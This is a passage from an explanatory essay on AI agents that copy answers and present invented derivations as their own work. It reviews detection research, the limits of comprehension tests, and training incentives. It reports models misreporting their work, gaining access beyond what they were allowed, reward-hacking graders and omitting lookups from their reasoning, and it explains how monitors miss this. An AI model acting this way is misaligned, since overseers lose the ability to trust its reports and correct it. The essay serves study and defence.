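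TRACE therefore detects that a model knew the answer early. In these experiments, the researchers had other evidence that the answer came from the prompt, because they had put it there and checked what happened when they changed it. Outside such experiments, a high score can also mean that the problem was easy for the agent. Wang and colleagues say the method suits problems where a model needs its written reasoning. It works less well on multiple-choice questions, where the model can guess, and with models that keep writing long after they have the answer.

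To run the test, an investigator must also be able to stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it continue from there, which providers of commercial models may not allow. The investigator needs some way to score the answers, but doesn't need access to activations. For a search agent, the pages it read would also have to stay in its context, since deleting them would remove what makes an early answer possible.

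### Resampling the reasoning

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, also used partial reasoning, but to find where a hint has its effect. They gave exam questions to a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with a hint that a professor favoured some wrong option. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that option at least ten percentage points more often. For each, they picked one reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

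They then put the start of that text into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated this with the text cut off after each sentence in turn, which showed how strongly the text up to that point led the model towards the hinted answer.

The text's pull toward the hinted answer usually grew gradually from beginning to end. If the model had simply picked the answer and then written a justification for it, the text might have contained one blatantly bad step, but the model without the hint didn't immediately reject any sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks the point where a reasoning model starts to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

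Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The written steps helped produce these answers, even though the hint kept biasing them in one direction, so a derivation is not always written after the answer is already settled. The same could happen to an agent that sees the factors of 8051 by accident and then honestly tries to work them out.

Resampling has serious weaknesses as a way of detecting laundering. The investigator has to know what the hint was in order to remove it, so the method can only test a source that is already suspected. It also takes a lot of computation, since a text of 50 sentences would need 5,000 continuations. And the signal depended on the answers being wrong. When a model without the hint starts drifting towards a wrong answer, something in the text must be pushing it there. But an honest derivation also makes the right answer more likely as it proceeds, so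 the same drift towards 83 × 97 would be very weak evidence of laundering.

### Genuine derivations and supplied answers

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) make the most direct comparison of the two kinds of derivation in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They used reasoning texts that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and others they produced themselves so they would know which came from a supplied answer.

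The labelled texts came from an existing benchmark of 1,303 answers by four models. People had judged 340 of the texts unfaithful, and 69% of those led to wrong answers. Because of this overlap, a method that only recognises wrong answers will seem to recognise unfaithful reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues therefore tested each method separately on right and wrong answers. The scores below are AUCs.

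| Method | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each step and see whether the answer changes | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Count steps that the earlier text doesn't support | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Ask a language model (GPT-4o-mini) to judge the text | 0.83 | 0.68 |

On wrong answers, the researchers found no sign that any automatic measure did better than chance. The language model did do better than chance, but clearly less well than on right answers.

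The first row is the most instructive for laundering. The step-removal measure takes an answer a and averages how much its probability changes when each of the T steps is deleted:

S = (1/T) × Σ |P(a | all steps) − P(a | all steps except step i)|

A high S is meant to show that the model really used its steps. But on right answers the AUC was 0.33, well below chance, so the measure tended to rate genuine reasoning as less faithful than post-hoc reasoning. An investigator who trusted it would tend to accuse models that had solved the problem and clear those that had copied the answer. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that can solve the problem will work out a missing step again, while a model that wrote a justification it couldn't otherwise have produced depends on the text as it stands. Jia and Mu's experiments on altered steps had already suggested this weakness in testing a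 derivation by breaking it, though in a less damaging form.

The language model's score of 0.83 measures its agreement with human labels, so the benchmark counts a derivation as genuine if it convinced the people who labelled it. The score shows that the model can spot much of what people can spot, but doesn't measure how well it would do on derivations that fool them.

The texts that the researchers produced themselves avoid this problem. In one set, made with seven open models, a model either solved a mathematics problem step by step or was given the correct answer and told to write convincing reasoning that led to it. The researchers discarded genuine solutions that were wrong, so both kinds of text ended in the correct answer.

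Simple features of the writing were nearly useless for telling genuine derivations from post-hoc ones in five of the seven models, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.55, and reached 0.64 and 0.67 in the other two. Probes trained on the models' activations did better in every case, but their AUCs ranged from 0.56 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to 0.81 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Even the Qwen probe would rank a random genuine derivation and a random post-hoc one the wrong way round about one time in five, which is far too often to support an accusation against a single agent.

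The researchers collected another set without telling the model to justify an answer. They asked a model again about problems it had got wrong, this time suggesting the correct answer but saying they weren't sure of it. They kept the responses that switched to that answer without mentioning the suggestion, which gave them 185 texts from Llama-3.1-8B and 70 from Qwen-2.5-7B. Probes separated these from genuine solutions with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.84 respectively, though some of this came from differences between the problems. The genuine solutions were to problems the model could solve at the first attempt, and a probe given only the question scored about 0.65.

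Some of these answers may also not have come from the suggestion. When the researchers gave Llama the same problems again without the suggestion, the model solved 59% of them, and it failed only 47 of the 185 problems on two further attempts. Its first failures were partly bad luck, and it might have solved some of the problems later anyway. Likewise, when any agent gives a right answer after seeing it, a single earlier failure doesn't show that the agent couldn't have found the answer itself.

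The two sets were poor substitutes for each other. Probes trained on the instructed justifications didn't detect the reasoning that people had labelled unfaithful, whether the answers were right or wrong. Probes trained on the unmentioned suggestions sometimes did, but only for particular combinations of model and problem set. These results suggest that a laundering detector trained on derivations a model was told to fake could do well on its own test set but fail on an agent that launders unprompted. Developers might choose such training data because a model can easily write thousands of examples and the labels are certain.

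### What internal activity can add

Barez and colleagues conclude that if a model takes a hidden shortcut and writes coherent reasoning, only access to its internals can reveal the shortcut. Whether that access is enough depends on when the activations are recorded. Angdembay and colleagues fed each finished text back into the model with the question, but without the instruction or suggestion that had supplied the answer, and recorded the activations then rather than during the original writing. Their probes could therefore detect only differences present in the text, including any that simpler tools missed. If an honest solver and a copyist submit the same derivation of 8051 word for word, this procedure produces the same activations for both, so no probe can tell them apart.

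Recording the activations during the original run avoids that limit, because the source is still in the context. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes to detect when a model would adopt a hinted answer and rationalise it without acknowledging the hint. Some of these probes predicted this before the model had written any reasoning, when it had read only the question and the hint, so the quality of the eventual derivation couldn't affect the result. According to Angdembay and colleagues' summary, these early probes were about as good as a monitor that read the whole text, and probes applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor. Anthropic's analysis of features in Mythos Preview also used activity at the time of the leak.

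Few judges could do this, because it takes access to the model's weights, labelled examples to train the probe on, and either stored activations or an exact copy of what was in the context. An answer recalled from memory is even harder to detect, because an investigator can't remove it from the prompt to get a clean comparison. Detecting that an answer is present also doesn't prove that the agent used it. An agent that factored 8051 by itself and then opened the page to check would also have 83 × 97 in its context while it wrote up its solution.

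## Why a comprehension test cannot show who found the solution

Almost any judge can question an agent, though few can read its activations. Someone who doubts the derivation of 8051 might ask the agent why it started from 90, whether the method works for other numbers, and what it would have done if 49 had not been a square. In a comprehension test, a judge asks questions like these after the agent submits its solution, to see whether the agent can explain, defend, vary and apply it.

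Teachers use comprehension tests with pupils, and they are a good way to catch one who copied a solution without understanding it. But an AI agent may well understand a solution it copied, and then its answers show little about where the solution came from.

### What understanding a solution involves

The philosopher Alison Hills holds that understanding why something is true takes a set of abilities, which Hills calls "cognitive control". Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, lists six of them. Applied to the fact that 8051 is 83 × 97, and to the reason that 8051 is 90² − 7², they are the abilities to:

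1. follow somebody else's explanation of why 8051 has these factors
2. explain it in one's own words
3. get from 90² − 7² to 83 × 97
4. do the same in a similar case, such as getting from 100² − 3² to 97 × 103, the factors of 9991
5. get from 83 × 97 back to 90² − 7² as the explanation
6. do the same in a similar case, by getting from 97 × 103 back to 100² − 3²

The agent that looked up the factors used the fifth ability to write its derivation. An agent that can write a good derivation after seeing the answer therefore already has much of what Hills means by understanding. The list leaves out the ability to start from 8051 alone and find either the squares or the factors, as the honest solver did.

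Hills's account does rule out parroting. Morita gives the example of Alice, who reads in a reliable textbook that the ammonia molecule is polar because it is shaped like a pyramid. Alice knows this, but she doesn't understand it if she can't work out that the bent shape of a water molecule makes water polar too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), Stephen Grimm similarly thinks that a person who understands how something works can anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. An agent that understands the factoring could say that the same method fails for 8050. The difference from 8100 becomes 50, which isn't a square, and later attempts fail too because twice an odd number is never a difference of two squares.

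Philosophers disagree about whether it matters how a person came to understand something. Jonathan Kvanvig thinks it matters very little. In one of his examples, a dyslexic reader misreads a history book full of errors, and by coincidence every misreading is true. Kvanvig says the reader can still understand the history. Duncan Pritchard and others object that understanding has to come from a reliable source or method. But Pritchard accepts that someone who happens to consult the one truthful source among many misleading ones can understand what it explains.

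A launderer can satisfy either side, since a web page with a correct solution is usually a reliable source. *Folk Attributions of Understanding* (2018) reports that ordinary people give luck only a minimal role when they judge whether somebody understands something. They treat knowledge the same way, which counts against Kvanvig's view that the two differ. According to Morita, we judge whether people know something by how they formed the belief, and whether they understand it by what they have become able to do.

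### The argument and its premises

If understanding consists of present abilities, there is a short argument against using comprehension tests to detect laundering:

1. A comprehension test measures what the agent can do now.
2. An able agent can reach that state by finding a solution or by studying one.
3. Both histories therefore predict the same test results.
4. So passing the test is no evidence of origination.

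The first premise is more secure for a language model than for a person. A model answers a question using only its context and its weights, the numbers set during training. Agents generally don't update their weights while they work, so solving a problem doesn't change them. Suppose a judge takes two copies of the same model, one that solved 8051 and one that looked it up, clears both contexts, and gives each copy only the problem and the identical derivation. The two copies will answer any question with exactly the same probabilities, so the solver has no advantage from having done the work.

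If the judge leaves the agents' contexts unchanged, the solver may still have its rough working and the copyist may still have the web page. The solver can then quote its working, but that is consulting a record, and the copyist can write working of its own.

The second premise requires that it be possible to gain understanding from somebody else's solution. Some philosophers come close to denying this. Myles Burnyeat pointed out that telling people something can give them knowledge but doesn't reliably give them understanding, and Hills thinks understanding is hard to pass on because abilities generally are. Both points allow for learning by study, in which the learner works to make sense of the explanation. Other philosophers think that even telling can be enough if the listener has the right background. For example, an agent that already knows some algebra needs only a line or two to see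 why 8051 factors as it does.

*The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (Klahr and Nigam, 2004) also provides experimental evidence. It compared children who were taught a method with children who discovered it. The method was to change only one thing at a time in an experiment. The children rolled balls down ramps to find out how far the balls travelled, and could change the steepness, length and surface of each ramp. An instructor showed half of them good and bad experiments and explained the difference. The other half had equal practice with the ramps, but no explanations or feedback.

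Of the 52 children who were taught the method, 40 mastered it, compared with 12 of the 52 who weren't. About a week later, an experimenter who didn't know which group each child had been in asked all the children to criticise two flawed science-fair posters. Children who had mastered the method through teaching made 12.5 valid criticisms on average, and those who had discovered it made 13.8. Children who hadn't mastered it averaged between 8 and 9.

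Klahr and Nigam found no statistically significant difference between the children who mastered the method by being taught and those who discovered it themselves. But only 12 children discovered it, which is too few to show that the groups were equal. Judging by the reported margins of error, the discoverers could have truly averaged anywhere from about two fewer criticisms than the taught children to four more. They may also have been more able to begin with.

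But an examiner who took mastery as a sign of discovery would have been wrong for 40 of these 52 masters. Teaching produced mastery more often than discovery did, so with groups of equal size, a child who had mastered the method had probably learned it from somebody else.

Dean and Kuhn (2005) replied that a single short session gives discovery little chance to work. They argue that children who keep meeting such problems over a longer period also gain "metastrategic" understanding, roughly a grasp of when and why to use a strategy. If they are right, an examiner might identify the discoverers by asking about that understanding. But their argument concerns children learning over months, and a model whose weights stay fixed during a task goes through nothing similar.

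The weakest step is from the second premise to the third. Agents can reach the same understanding by either route, but not necessarily equally often. If many agents that copy a solution study it badly, passing the test is some evidence that an agent found the solution itself, and the strength of that evidence depends on the pass rates of the two groups.

### What a pass is worth

Let L be the share of agents that launder, s the pass rate of launderers and o the pass rate of originators. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an agent that passed was laundering is

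P(laundering | pass) = L × s / (L × s + (1 − L) × o).

Suppose that 20% of agents launder, that 97% of them pass because they have studied the solution, and that 95% of originators pass. Out of 1,000 agents, 194 launderers and 760 originators pass, so the chance that an agent that passed was laundering is

194 / (194 + 760) ≈ 20.3%.

A comprehension test leaves the judge no better able to tell who found the solution. Copyists may even do better than solvers, because published solutions are often cleaner than the route a solver took, and a copyist that expects questions can prepare for them.

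Now suppose that launderers study less carefully and only half of them pass. Then 100 launderers and 760 originators pass, and the chance of laundering falls to

100 / (100 + 760) ≈ 11.6%.

The table gives the results for other pass rates, with the other two numbers unchanged.

| Launderers who pass | Chance of laundering after a pass | Chance of laundering after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0% | 80.0% |
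| 50% | 11.6% | 71.4% |
| 80% | 17.4% | 50.0% |
| 95% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 97% | 20.3% | 13.0% |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the test catches careless copying and that the judge can learn less from the results as agents get better at studying the solutions they look up. A developer who rewarded agents for passing would probably speed up this decline.

An average pass rate of 50% can also combine two different groups. Half of the launderers might study the solution properly and pass 97% of the time, while the other half barely read it and pass 3% of the time. The test would then remove nearly all the careless launderers but few of the careful ones, who would make up 97% of the launderers who passed.

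Asking more questions helps only if launderers do worse on them than agents that derived the solution. Suppose launderers pass each of ten independent questions 97% of the time and the other agents pass 95% of the time. If an agent passes all ten, the chance that it laundered the solution rises from 20% to about 23.5%. A judge who is reassured by the perfect record would therefore estimate that chance slightly less accurately than one who had asked nothing.

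### Follow-up problems

A judge could ask the agent to factor another number, such as 9991. The next square is 10,000, the difference is 9, and so

9991 = 100² − 3² = 97 × 103.

An agent that had copied 83 × 97 without any idea of the method would probably fail this test, unless it could look up the new number's factors too. But the agent that wrote out Fermat's method for 8051 can do the same for the new number. Its success shows that it can use the method, and perhaps that it could have factored 8051 unaided, but not that it did.

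A harder follow-up would be to factor 2041, where Fermat's method takes forty attempts but trial division soon reaches 13. An agent that switched to trial division would show some judgement about when each method works well, but it could still have looked up the factors of 8051.

A judge who only wants to measure the agent's ability may not need to know how the agent got its solution for 8051. A new problem that the agent can't look up measures its ability directly. The problem has to be different enough, though, because a worked example makes similar problems easier. *Executable Functional Abstractions* (2025) tested this with programs that generate many variants of one mathematics problem. When the prompt included a variant that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, had solved correctly, the model's pass rate on other variants rose by 16.65% on average. An agent that factors 9991 with the solution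 for 8051 still in its context may be relying on the copied idea, so the result could overstate how well it would do without that solution.

A follow-up problem doesn't help much for the other purposes. An agent could copy the first solver's factors of 8051 and then factor any number of new integers correctly, but its agreement on 8051 would still be worthless as a second opinion. Skill with a method also doesn't show who deserves credit for a result, since every expert in a field can apply other people's theorems.

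### Questions about the search

It seems more promising to ask about what a finished solution leaves out, such as what the agent tried first, where it got stuck and when it noticed the idea that worked. An agent that solved the problem itself should be able to answer, and a web page usually won't contain the answers.

But the agent can invent these answers as easily as it can invent a derivation. It might say that it tried dividing 8051 by 3, 7, 11 and 13, suspected a trick, and noticed that 8100 was close. That account is consistent with the mathematics and resembles what Pomerance remembers doing as a schoolboy. A judge might notice that an invented dead end would have led to the answer, but this check, like looking for bent steps in a derivation, catches only an agent that makes a mistake.

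Honest agents may not give reliable answers either, because models can misdescribe how they reached a result. An honest agent whose reasoning is no longer in its context has to guess how it went, just as a launderer does. An honest agent factoring 8051 may have no dead ends to report, because the first square it tried worked. A judge who expected to hear about failed attempts would then find the launderer more convincing.

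These questions become useful if the judge can compare the answers with a record of what the agent did. Most of the evidence then comes from the record, which would be informative even without the answers.

### Oral examinations

Universities have long used spoken questioning to check students' work, and they are returning to it because of AI. *The Gen Z stare meets the mysterious perfect homework assignment* (Gecker, 2026) describes American universities bringing back oral exams after a run of suspiciously perfect homework. Some educators want software to do the questioning. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model was instructed to decide whether a student was the "genuine author" of the work by asking four or five probing questions and judging the depth, coherence and accuracy of the replies. A student who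 had closely studied someone else's essay could do well on all three.

Some evidence suggests that questioning works on students. In slides from Deakin University, the assessment researcher Phillip Dawson reports that oral examinations detected 100% of contract cheating, in which students pay somebody else to do their work. He adds that this "seems too good" and needs follow-up before publication, so the result is at best preliminary. A later article from Deakin University says that the University of South Australia has recorded no breaches of academic integrity in its final examinations since it began using oral exams in some science degrees in 2022. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that questioning can identify who produced an earlier piece of work, because in these exams the work being assessed is the student's performance in front of the examiner.

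Nicole Brownlie, an education researcher, is more doubtful, pointing out in *Oral exams are making a comeback to stop AI cheating* that a student could use AI to rehearse convincing answers, while one who wrote every word might freeze under pressure. The exams also vary a lot. In one study Brownlie cites, from Norwegian secondary schools, the discussion after a student's presentation lasted from 7 to 23 minutes. A follow-up study found that the same examiners asked some students fewer than ten questions and others nearly 50.

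Even if the 100% figure held up, it would not carry over to capable AI agents. Students usually buy an essay to avoid learning the material. Learning it well enough to defend the essay would take much of the time they meant to save, and many don't do it. Few of them therefore pass, so a pass is good evidence that a student did the work. An agent can study a solution in seconds and often knows the subject already from training. It can also keep the full text in its context and consult it during the questioning.

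The same problem can appear even when people aren't cheating. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured how well 35 students, academics and software developers understood code they had written themselves and code they had produced with a language model. Each participant wrote one short program alone and produced another with the model's help. The experimenter then planted four errors in each program and asked the participant to find them. For comparison, participants also searched for five errors in a program they had never seen.

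| Code | Errors found | Average time on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the model | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

So people did understand their own code better, but the difference is too small to identify an author. Suppose an examiner thinks it equally likely that somebody wrote a program alone or produced it with the model, and that person finds one planted error. The chance that they wrote it alone rises only from 50% to

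0.885 / (0.885 + 0.800) ≈ 52.5%.

People who wrote their own code owed part of their advantage to memory. They said they recognised 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34.3% in the code made with the model. An agent with a copied solution in its context has the original in front of it. Oertel and colleagues also hid the purpose of the study at first so that people wouldn't study their code unusually closely. Participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood less, but anyone who expected a test would presumably prepare for it, which would narrow the gap.

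### Solvers who cannot explain

A comprehension test can also make an honest agent look guilty. If 97% of 200 launderers and 95% of 800 originators pass, then 6 launderers and 40 originators fail. A judge who treated failure as proof of laundering would wrongly accuse 40 of the 46 agents that failed, or 87%.

People often have skills they can't explain. Philosophers often cite chicken-sexers, who can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. In Oertel and colleagues' study, people missed more than a tenth of the errors planted in code they had written within the previous few hours. After controlling for coding skill, the researchers also found that people with more professional experience searched slightly more slowly.

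Language models show a related weakness. In *Explain-Query-Test*, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had models write an explanation of a topic, generate questions and answers from it, and then answer the questions. The models wrote detailed explanations but did less well at answering questions about them. A model can evidently fail a test on a text it wrote itself, although these were older models and explaining a topic isn't the same as solving a problem.

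An agent that solved a problem during a long task may have lost its working to context compaction. It would then have to reconstruct an explanation from the result, and on a hard problem it might fail, particularly if its first success had depended on luck.

### Proofs of knowledge

Cryptographers have a more rigorous test of what somebody has, called a proof of knowledge. The prover convinces a verifier that it has a secret, such as a password or the factors of a large number. The factors of 8051 are a small example.

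The verifier privately picks a number, say 1,000, squares it and divides the result by 8051. The remainder is 1,676. The verifier announces only this remainder and asks for a number whose square leaves the same remainder. Four numbers below 8051 work: 1,000, 3,656, 4,395 and 7,051. An agent that has the factors, 83 and 97, can find them by solving the problem for each factor separately and combining the results.

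Suppose the agent replies 3,656. The verifier subtracts the original number:

3,656 − 1,000 = 2,656 = 32 × 83

The difference shares the factor 83 with 8051. A reply of 4,395 would have revealed 97 in the same way. The agent can't tell which of the four numbers the verifier started from, so about half of its correct replies will reveal a factor. Anybody who can answer such challenges reliably can therefore factor 8051. An agent could try every possibility with a number this small, so real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

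In this simple version, the prover gives the verifier the factors. More elaborate versions, called zero-knowledge proofs, reveal only that the prover has the secret. Under the formal definition, which covers both cases, a procedure is a proof of knowledge if an efficient method, called an extractor, could recover the secret by interacting with any prover that passes often enough.

The definition covers what the prover has, but not how the prover got it. A thief with a stolen password passes as reliably as its owner. An agent that copied 83 and 97 from a web page can compute the same four numbers as one that found the factors by Fermat's method, so both pass at the same rate. In the notation above, s equals o, so a 20% chance of laundering stays at 20% however many challenges the verifier sets.

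Comprehension tests are less precise, since there is no agreed list of everything a person who understands a proof must be able to do. Greater precision wouldn't help with laundering, because any agent that had studied the solution well enough to understand it would pass even a perfect test. Having a password is good evidence of being its owner because owners keep their passwords secret, but when anybody can find a solution online, understanding it is not good evidence of having derived it.

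### The experiment that would settle the pass rates

How well a comprehension test works in practice depends on how often solvers and copyists pass it. Researchers could measure this by giving the same questions to agents that solved a problem and agents that received its solution to study. There appears to be no published experiment of exactly this kind.

The closest study is about AI tutoring. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, act as a student while a larger teacher model read its reasoning and could interrupt once to help. The student then tried a new problem that required the same skill. It had no record of the earlier problem in one condition, its own unaided attempt in another, and the attempt the teacher had helped with in a third. In the last two conditions, the student was also told whether its earlier answer was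 right. Each subject had 100 pairs of problems.

| Subject | Change in accuracy with its own attempt | Change in accuracy with the assisted attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −1 point | −2 points |
| Debugging code | −3 points | −4 points |
| Brain teasers | +3 points | +4 points |

The changes are relative to having no record, and none was statistically reliable. Doing the work alone and getting help led to almost the same results, as the argument predicts. This supports the argument only weakly, because neither record improved the student's performance, so there was hardly any learning to compare. Many of the student's own attempts were also wrong, and the teacher often gave a strong hint instead of a full solution.

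A better experiment would use new problems that have no published solutions for the agents to recall and that the model solves about half the time. Whenever an agent solved a problem unaided, the researchers would give its submitted derivation to a fresh copy of the same model to study. Each solver would then have a matching copyist with the same problem and the same text. This pairing matters because Angdembay and colleagues' probes could partly distinguish genuine solutions from suggested ones just by detecting which problems were easy.

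Examiners would question a solver and a copyist without knowing which was which. They would ask each agent to explain the solution, defend its steps, solve variants and describe how it found the solution, then guess which one was the solver. The agents would keep their contexts, since two copies of a model with identical contexts are bound to perform equally. Some copyists should also be agents that looked up a solution without being told to and chose to hide it, because detectors trained on derivations that models were told to fake did poorly on other fake derivations.

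The researchers should repeat the experiment with models of increasing ability. If the argument is right, the copyists' pass rate will approach the solvers' as the models improve. Detecting the difference would then require many more agents. About twenty in each group would be enough to tell a pass rate of 95% from one of 50%, but telling 95% from 97% would take about 1,500 in each group.

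## Which training incentives make it likely

An agent is more likely to learn laundering if it pays better than honest work. A simple payoff model shows when it does. An agent must factor numbers such as 8051 unaided. A grader gives 1 point for a correct answer that it accepts as the agent's own work and nothing for a wrong one. The agent can solve a problem by itself with probability p, so honest work earns p points on average. A lookup finds the right answer with probability 0.9. If the agent launders that answer, the grader notices with probability d and takes away 1 point. Laundering is then worth

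0.9(1 − d) − d = 0.9 − 1.9d.

With p = 0.3 and d = 0.05, laundering earns about 0.81 points and honest work earns 0.3. Laundering stops paying when the two are equal, which happens at

d = (0.9 − p) / 1.9.

| The agent's best honest option | Average reward | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem, with p = 0.8 | 0.80 | 5% |
| Looking up the answer and saying so, if this earns 0.5 | 0.50 | 21% |
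| Solving the problem, with p = 0.3 | 0.30 | 32% |
| Solving the problem, with p = 0.05 | 0.05 | 45% |

The incentive to launder is strongest on problems the agent can't solve. Ren and colleagues similarly found more solution hacks on harder problems. Giving credit for disclosed lookups helps because the agent can then earn credit without hiding the lookup.

A developer could also raise the penalty. If agents lost 5 points when caught, a detection rate of about 10% would be enough at p = 0.3. But if the grader also wrongly flags 5% of honest agents, honest work earns an average of only 0.95 × 0.3 − 0.05 × 5 = 0.035 points, and the required detection rate rises to about 15%. A developer who sets heavy penalties therefore needs a grader that rarely flags honest agents.

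This payoff model is incomplete. Training strengthens whatever the agent happened to try that scored well, without the agent calculating any payoffs. An agent that never tries laundering therefore can't learn it this way, and training in honesty may keep it from trying. Behaviour rewarded in one setting can also carry over to settings where it earns no reward. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributes the AI's reckless actions mainly to this kind of accidental generalisation, though it thinks successful reward hacks in training may have contributed.

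Developers often can't trace a behaviour to one incentive. After a security incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic searched the model's training for the source of its biased reasoning but couldn't identify a single root cause.

### Rewards for the right answer

If the reward depends only on the final answer, d is zero and a lookup earns the full 0.9. Developers commonly train search agents this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a standard recipe, Search-R1, in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching and earns a reward only if its final answer exactly matches the reference answer. This is reasonable when the task is to find something, but the agent may keep looking up answers when someone asks for its own work.

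Some recipes also reward searching itself. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists one that rewards repeated search attempts. *LexiHorizon* (2026) adds a bonus for search effort, but only if the answer earns some credit, because an unconditional bonus could encourage pointless searches. *SAAS* (2026) instead deducts points for unnecessary searches when the answer is fully correct. That might stop an agent from looking up the factors of 8051 if it could find them itself. But *SAAS* doesn't penalise necessary searches, so it does little to prevent laundering on problems the agent can't solve alone, where laundering increases reward the most. These rewards also don't depend on whether the agent admits that it searched.

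The training algorithm can make a rare success on a hard problem count for a lot. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, describe a common one called GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and scores each attempt relative to the others:

A = (R − μ) / σ

Each attempt gets a score A = (R − μ)/σ, where R is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely. Suppose only one of eight attempts at a hard problem succeeds, and it does so by laundering. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the laundered attempt gets an A of about 2.65. On an easy problem where seven of the eight attempts succeed, a laundered success gets only 0.38. Every word in an attempt gets the same A, so training reinforces the search query and the false derivation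 together.

Reports from real training runs describe behavior close to solution laundering. When Mythos Preview was blocked during training, it sometimes found ways to get more access than it had been given, including to recover deliberately hidden information. Anthropic's automated review flagged this kind of escalation in about 0.2% of training episodes. In at least a few, the model cited sources or tools it hadn't consulted. An early version also knowingly submitted incorrect proofs on difficult mathematics problems. Together, these behaviors include both parts of laundering, getting at a hidden answer and misreporting the work, though none of them is quite laundering itself.

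To find out which habits came from later training, Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its base model, the version that had only learned to predict text. Researchers took transcripts in which a trained version had misbehaved, cut them off just before the misbehaviour, and had both models continue. The final model cheated on tasks and overstepped its instructions more often than the base model, but it was modestly less likely to deceive or conceal.

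Since laundering combines cheating with concealment, the comparison doesn't show whether training made it more common overall. It does suggest that training increased the tendency to cheat more than the tendency to conceal it. Anthropic warns that a base model has no clear natural behaviour in such conversations, and that the transcripts may already have contained subtle misbehaviour for it to continue. Picking transcripts in which a trained version had misbehaved would also tend to make the trained model look worse, so the rise in cheating is less certain and the fall in concealment more convincing. In some cases, the researchers traced a behaviour to training data that had directly reinforced something very similar.

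### Rewards for reasoning that looks right

A process reward usually judges only what the agent wrote, and models can learn to satisfy such a grader without doing the work. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which a model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and a weaker model that was bad at counting graded the result. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence meant to have twelve words, regardless of its actual length. As training went on, the grader became worse at detecting failures.

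A laundered derivation of 8051 would satisfy even a much better grader, and it may score higher than an honest attempt with a few wrong turns.

The effect on honesty is worse if the grader also reads the chain of thought. Suppose the agent's chain of thought mentions the web page, and this raises the detection rate from 5% to 60%. Laundering is then worth 0.9 − 1.9 × 0.6 = −0.24 points. The agent gains about 1.05 points by leaving out the mention, whereas learning to solve every problem by itself would raise the value of honest work by only 0.7. Omitting a sentence is also much easier to learn than factoring numbers. Training could therefore teach the agent to leave out the mention long before it taught the agent to stop looking up answers.

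Developers know about this risk, and some try to keep the chain of thought away from the reward. In training Mythos Preview, an error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of episodes, which involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic doesn't know how much this changed the model's reasoning, but thinks it may have affected the model's ability to reason without writing it down or to keep secrets. Anthropic says the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to the brokerage Webull, Anthropic later estimated the exposure at no less than 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and aims to get it below 0.1%.

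Fixing these errors may not solve the problem. Redwood Research's article offers a guess that Anthropic's models leave more out of their chains of thought than OpenAI's do, and that the accidents aren't the main reason. Training grades the model's visible answers, and a model that doesn't sharply separate those answers from its private reasoning may polish both. If so, hiding the chain of thought from the grader would only partly protect it. This is one outside researcher's speculation, but it fits the fact that models learn general habits as well as tricks for particular graders.

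Teaching a model correct steps doesn't immediately make it use them. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), models trained on worked solutions to tasks such as sorting went through a phase of getting answers right without following the steps properly. The gap closed with more training, so a developer who stopped early could end up with a model whose answers were better than its derivations.

### Rules that cost more to admit breaking

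A rule against lookups can encourage laundering if the grader rarely catches agents that break it. In the payoff model, an agent that sees a forbidden answer by accident, as Mythos Preview did, loses 1 point under a strict grader and gets 0 under a lenient one if it admits what it saw. It gets 0.3 if it ignores the answer and works out its own, and about 0.81 if it launders the answer.

Admitting the accident is the worst of the three choices for the agent, even though it is the one the developer most needs. A harsher penalty for every known breach makes this worse, because an agent that confesses is always penalized, while one that stays silent is penalized only 5% of the time. The rule works better if disclosure reduces the penalty.

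The Mythos Preview episode illustrates this incentive but doesn't show that the incentive caused the concealment, because nobody varied the strictness of the rule. The evidence that rules alone are weak is better, since Anthropic found during the model's training that prompts asking it not to work around restrictions were not always effective.

### Training on reasoning written with the answer in view

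Developers have also deliberately trained models on derivations written backwards from known answers. The best-known early method is STaR, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, designed to teach a model to reason without needing thousands of worked examples from people. It repeats a simple cycle:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question in a large set.
2. The researchers keep the reasoning that led to correct answers.
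3. For each question the model got wrong, they show it the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads there. They call this step "rationalization".
4. They delete the supplied answer from the prompt and train the original model on all the reasoning that reached correct answers.

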